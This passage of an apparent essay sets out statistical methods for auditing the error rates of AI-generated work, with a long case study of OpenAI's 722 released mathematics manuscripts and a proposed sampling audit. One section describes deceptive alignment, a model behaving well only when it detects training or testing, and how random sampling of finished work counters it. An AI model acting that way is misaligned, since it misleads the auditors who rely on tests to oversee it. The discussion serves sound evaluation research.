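| S-shaped, levelling off near 7.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Quadratic | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Doubling at each level | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Cubic | 1% | 2% | 4% | 13% | 35% |

The forecasts for level 5 differ by a factor of five, and the three measurements can't show which is right. Doubling looks the most natural only because it is the simplest rule that fits. The cubic curve could describe a system that starts to need a technique it has never learned.

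Real measurements would be consistent with an even wider range of trends. With 300 audits per level, the auditors would have found 3, 6 and 12 errors, giving 95 per cent intervals for the error rate of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, 0.7 to 4.3 per cent and 2.1 to 6.9 per cent. A constant error rate of 2.5 per cent lies inside all three intervals, although the three counts taken together make it doubtful.

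If level 4 became checkable, auditing it would quickly rule out the cubic curve. Separating the other three would be slow, because the quadratic and doubling curves differ by only one percentage point there, and reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 2,600 audits.

The trend also depends on what "difficulty" means. Auditors might measure it by the length of a proof or the time a specialist would need, but a problem that takes people a long time may be easy for an AI system, and the reverse also happens. If the uncheckable problems are hard in a different way from the checkable ones, they don't belong on the same curve.

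Recent results suggest caution about extending a sample's results to harder cases. Jones and colleagues found that some trends in AI failures hold well enough to make useful forecasts, but they extrapolated from common queries to rare ones of the same kind. Schwarzer and Niekum came closer to testing a change in difficulty. In one version of the password game, they made the forecast only from the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and tested it on stronger kinds. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training then reduced it by a factor of about 59, but this required samples of the stronger attempts, and auditors of uncheckable work would not have equivalent samples.

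In the proof-screening study by Nie and colleagues, repeated votes rejected almost the same share of invalid proofs on research-level problems as on competition problems, while the share rejected by the best trained system fell by almost a third. A trend measured for one system may therefore not apply to another. That study measured how well models detect errors, and the password game measured how well a forecast predicts leaks. Neither measured how the error rate of an AI system's own reasoning changes from easy problems to hard ones.

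In the most useful test, auditors would fit a curve to results from the three easiest levels, record a forecast for the fourth, and only then check the fourth. If such forecasts fail at levels that can be checked, nobody should rely on them for work that can't be. Several successes would make extending the curve to uncheckable work more credible, but error rates could still rise sharply just past the last checkable level, because training can correct a system only where someone recognises its mistakes.

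### New versions and new tasks

Developers replace models every few months and often change a model's instructions or tools in between. An audit of the old version is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

A change in the mix of tasks is easier to handle. In the earlier example, short and long proofs had error rates of 1 and 10 per cent, and the overall rate was 2.8 per cent. If half of next month's proofs are long, the expected overall rate rises to 5.5 per cent, even though the system has not become worse. Auditors who sampled the two groups separately can calculate the new rate without new readings, but they can't do this for a kind of task that the old file didn't contain.

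Small changes in the tasks can matter a lot for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of tasks can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A test set that closely resembles real use on average is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

The practical answer is to keep auditing. Suppose experts read 20 random proofs a week and the error rate jumps from 1 to 5 per cent after an update. In the first week, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error, compared with 18 per cent if the rate had not changed, so one error is only a weak warning. If they wait five weeks and raise the alarm only if they find at least four errors in 100 proofs, they have a 74 per cent chance of detecting the jump. Without a jump, the chance of a false alarm would be 1.8 per cent.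 By then, a system that writes 1,000 proofs a week will have produced about 250 wrong ones. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much harm those proofs can do.

Continuous measurement also helps with rare failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to indicate how close a system is to an unwanted behaviour. The forecast would then use current queries, so changes in what people ask would affect it less.

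Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to produce more elaborate experiments. If they are right, the share of the work that can be checked may also shrink. An audit restricted to checkable work could then yield the same low error rate every year while covering less and less of what the system does.

### Systems that expect to be examined

A system may also behave differently when there are signs that its work will be examined. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case called *deceptive alignment*, in which a model uses clues about whether it is in training to behave well only there. A difference can also arise without any intent to deceive, because exam questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, and a system trained on many of them may handle them better than users' untidy requests.

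A separate test measures a system's behaviour under test conditions. If the system answers all 300 test questions correctly, the upper bound of 1 per cent on its error rate applies to similar questions asked in the same way. Extending that bound to ordinary work requires assuming that the system handles it the same way as test questions.

Sampling at random from finished work removes part of that assumption. The system produced the outputs before the auditors drew the sample, so it could not have taken more care over the chosen ones. The auditors don't need to know its motives or whether it can recognise a test.

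A sample can't show that the file it was drawn from is typical. If a developer audits only a one-month trial, the sample represents only the trial. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling ordinary work throughout the year, including work from before anyone announced an audit. They also need the complete record, not just a list of deliverables.

Sampling also does not help with a failure that depends on rare circumstances. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the system might encounter in use. This would require methods that can estimate very low probabilities for large trained models. The existing methods that need no example of the failure work only on small or untrained networks.

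## The 722 mathematics manuscripts as a test case

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an AI model that it had not released. They contain claimed full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. They resemble the file of 10,000 proofs in the running example in that the list is fixed, a computer can check some of the proofs, and there are far too few specialists to read the rest. People have found errors, but nobody can estimate an error rate from them because none of the checks so far is known to have used a random sample.

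### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release on GitHub, with rules for revising and citing the papers. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

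International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. That is about one published family for every eleven problems attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that this rate is far below the 45 per cent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two figures may refer to different problems or different standards of success. By Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

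This selection makes the error rate hard to guess. Suppose the model wrote 300 correct proofs and 3,700 wrong ones, and OpenAI's screening passed every correct proof and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then publish 374 proofs, of which 74, or 20 per cent, would be wrong. If the screening passed only 0.2 per cent of the wrong proofs, about 2 per cent of the published proofs would be wrong. The real numbers could be very different, since the model may have given up on many problems instead of writing a wrong proof.

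About 42 per cent of the main results are formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is roughly 156 formalised families and 216 unformalised ones. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalised results may contain errors.

### The first withdrawals and revisions

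OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation.

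The three withdrawals are 0.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, and all 17 changes are 2.4 per cent. The first figure is a minimum for the share that was seriously wrong on release. The second also counts trivial faults, such as an old citation. But some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions, according to a report in The Conversation cited by Infobae.

How people found these errors affects how many more we should expect. Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that experts detected the sign error. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Many more errors probably remain if a few outsiders came across the error while reading papers that interested them, but there is less reason to expect more if OpenAI carefully rechecked every manuscript. Both accounts may be partly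 true. If OpenAI and outside readers each published a list of the errors they had found independently, the overlap would give a rough estimate of how many both had missed.

The three withdrawn papers also show how errors cluster. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see one error spread across several manuscripts.

### Mistakes in eleven papers out of eleven

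The proof-checking system OSVerify found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints. These preprints appear to belong to the October release, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) cites them and the release under the same reference.

If the 11 were a random sample, we could be about 95 per cent confident that at least 76 per cent of the manuscripts contain a mistake that OSVerify could find, because 0.76^11 is about 0.05. This is more than thirty times the share that OpenAI changed in the first day. Both figures can be right, since a strict checker may flag a missing detail that any specialist could fill in. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his group's systems, and specialists would have to confirm each mistake and judge how serious it is.

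Another case in Liu's notes suggests that an AI reviewer's failure to find errors is weak evidence that a paper is correct. Three leading AI systems reviewed a number-theory paper over 12 rounds and found no error, but OSVerify found one while running on an older model.

### What mathematicians have read

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant and said that only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae, citing New Scientist. The share of formalised results may therefore vary a lot between fields, and estimating an error rate for number theory would require a separate sample.

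Other readers could not follow the work well enough to judge it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. The paper was badly written, but its theorem may still be true. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that the work was "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell how much weight to give that verdict without knowing how often the model labels correct proofs this way.

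Andrew Sutherland, an experienced mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A random audit could test this forecast.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the broadest reading so far, surveys 38 of the 372 families to extract new mathematical ideas. An AI system read each family, and a later review compared theorem statements and selected arguments with the originals. Xie chose the families because their problems were prominent, and does not claim to have verified the proofs. The error rate in these families could be lower than in the rest if famous problems were checked more before release, or higher if they are harder.

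### The formalised results

Xie's survey also shows why a "formalised" label needs checking. Xie gave the main result this label in 19 of the 38 families, though two of these received only a partial inspection. In five other families, the formal proof covered only a companion result. Xie did not run Lean on any of them.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to compare the structure of AI-written and human-written proofs. This gives some outside evidence that the code runs, but Aryal was not checking whether the formal statements matched the manuscripts. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they matched. According to Xie, the repository's catalogue listed the formalisations' review status as "unchecked".

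In at least one documented case, the Lean version of a theorem does not match the manuscript. Qiu and colleagues describe an OpenAI manuscript whose theorem requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits the requirement that the complex be two-dimensional, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Whether such an omission is harmful depends on the theorem. If the theorem covers all complexes of a certain kind, dropping the condition makes the formal claim stronger. But the claim becomes weaker if the theorem says that a complex with some property exists, and the formal proof may then not establish what the manuscript says.

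Liu reports a similar dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A month before the release of the 722 manuscripts, the company announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof comes with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. The dispute is over whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. Running the certificate again can't settle this, because that only checks the proof of the formal statement.

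### A test with a known number of attempts

First Proof, a test held in February 2026, shows the benefit of knowing the number of attempts. Eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas from their own current research and at first kept their answers encrypted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at all ten with an internal model. Liu reports that about five of OpenAI's solutions were considered correct after expert review. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent.

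Five correct solutions out of ten is a success rate of 50 per cent. If the ten lemmas were a random sample of similar problems, the 95 per cent interval would run from 19 to 81 per cent. The organisers didn't draw them at random, so even this wide range may not apply to other problems. But the failures are visible, and nobody could have calculated the rate if OpenAI had published only the solutions it considered best.

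First impressions of the solutions were also unreliable. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers decrypted the answers, and that a full review would take days. The organisers planned a second round with tighter controls.

First Proof had two advantages over the October release. Outsiders chose the problems, and they already knew the answers. For most of the 372 families, nobody has an independent answer to compare with OpenAI's, so an audit has to start with the proofs.

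### An audit of the 372 families

The auditors' list should contain the 372 families as they stood on 6 October. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so referees can still judge the original texts. An audit of the latest versions would also be useful, but it would measure the work after other people had repaired it. Two results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the usual procedure, so auditors should read both separately, whether or not the random draw selects them.

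They should then divide the families into those whose main result has a formal proof and those whose main result does not. The five families in Xie's survey with only a companion result formalised belong in the second group.

The auditors should sample families instead of individual manuscripts, since two papers in the same family may share an argument. Some families also depend on results elsewhere in the release, so referees should record whether an error arose in the family itself or came from another one. If ten sampled families fail because of the same lemma, the audit should report ten wrong results and trace them all to that lemma.

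Before the draw, the auditors have to define the grades of error.

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | The main claim is unproved, and specialists can't repair the argument in the time allowed | The sign error behind the three withdrawals |
| Repairable | The main claim holds after someone corrects a step | A repaired proof |
| Cosmetic | The theorem and proof are unaffected | An outdated citation |
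| Unsettled | Specialists can't decide | A paper that an expert could not follow |

Auditors need a separate rule for missing conditions. If a theorem fails only in a trivial case, adding a condition is a repair. But if the added condition removes the hard part of the open problem, the auditors should count the error as fatal, because the manuscript has not solved the problem it claims to solve.

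**Unformalised results.** Two specialists read each sampled family without seeing each other's reports, and a third settles any disagreement. If the auditors draw 50 of the 216 families, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Families with fatal errors, out of 50 | Estimate for all 216 | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 | 22 | 40 |

If a random sample of 50 families contains no flaws, up to 11 of the 216 families, or about 5 per cent, could still be flawed at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 11 flawed families, the sample would miss all of them 5.1 per cent of the time. With 12, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. Lowering the limit to two families would require checking 136 families, almost two-thirds of the group, and finding no flaws.

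The limit of 11 holds only if the referees recognise every fatal error. If a pair of referees catches only three-quarters of them, the limit after a clean sample rises to 15. If the referees find no fatal errors but can't settle three of the 50 families because the papers are unreadable, counting those three as wrong raises the limit from 11 to 29.

**Planted errors.** To measure how much the referees miss, the auditors could take 20 results with formal proofs, insert a fatal mistake into each written argument, and mix the altered papers with the others. A formal proof may use a different argument from the written one, so someone must first check that the written version is sound. Because the originals are public, a referee who compared the two texts would find the change at once, so the auditors would have to rewrite the altered papers and ask all the referees not to consult the repository.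 If pairs of referees caught 15 of the 20 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity would be 75 per cent, with an interval from 51 to 91.

Assigning two referees to each of the 50 sampled families and 20 altered papers requires 140 readings, not counting disputes. Some manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages, according to Xie. If an average reading took two weeks, the total would be 280 weeks, or more than six years of one person's working time. That is feasible if 140 specialists each give two weeks, but small fields may not have enough specialists.

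**Formalised results.** A computer first rebuilds every Lean proof. Referees then read only the formal statements and their definitions. If they check 60 of the 156 families and find no mismatch, at most six of the 156 have a mismatch that they would recognise. Browning's team found mistakes in 22 per cent of its own reviewed formalisations. At that rate, about 13 of the 60 sampled families would have mistakes.

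**Replication.** For each of the 50 unformalised families in the sample, the auditors could choose the lemma the proof depends on most and one other at random. A mathematician or a different AI system would then try to decide whether each lemma is true, without seeing OpenAI's argument. Because the manuscripts are now public, an AI replicator must have a training cutoff before 6 October 2026 and no web access.

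Replication could also cover families outside the sample. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each original result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even if a single lemma cost as much as a whole result, three attempts at one lemma from each of the 216 unformalised families would cost about $65,000 to $650,000. Experts would still have to resolve the disagreements, many of which could arise because the models available for replication may be less capable than the unreleased one.

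Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, which a second party can test directly if they are explicit objects. But Xie finds that many proofs in the survey show that something exists without constructing it. One manuscript claims a new limit on the speed of matrix multiplication but gives no algorithm that anyone could run. Another claims a faster method for computing Fourier transforms, which break signals into frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the saving as a change in the power of a logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. No timing test could confirm a difference that small, so the only way to check the claim is to check the proof.

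An AI checker could also sort the 216 families before the draw, so that specialists spend more time on doubtful ones. But this works only if the checker's verdicts differ between papers. OSVerify found a mistake in every one of the 11 preprints, and a checker like that would first have to separate fatal mistakes from minor ones.

### What the audit would leave unknown

An error rate describes the manuscripts as a group, so even an audit that found no errors would not establish that a particular famous result is correct. Separate checks are needed for results such as the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science, and the claimed proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra, is not amenable.

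The audit also couldn't measure how often the model fails, because more than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems have no result in the release. The model may have reported failure on some of them, written wrong proofs of others, and solved others in ways that OpenAI considered too minor to publish. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

These failures matter to anyone who wants to use the model on a new problem. In the earlier illustration, the model wrote 300 correct proofs and 3,700 wrong ones, so only 7.5 per cent of all its proofs were correct, compared with 80 per cent of the published ones. The 7.5 per cent figure would be the relevant one for users, who would see the model's answer before any screening. To estimate this rate, auditors would need to sample from the complete list of attempts, including the prompts and every answer. According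 to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI has published prompts for only ten of the proofs.
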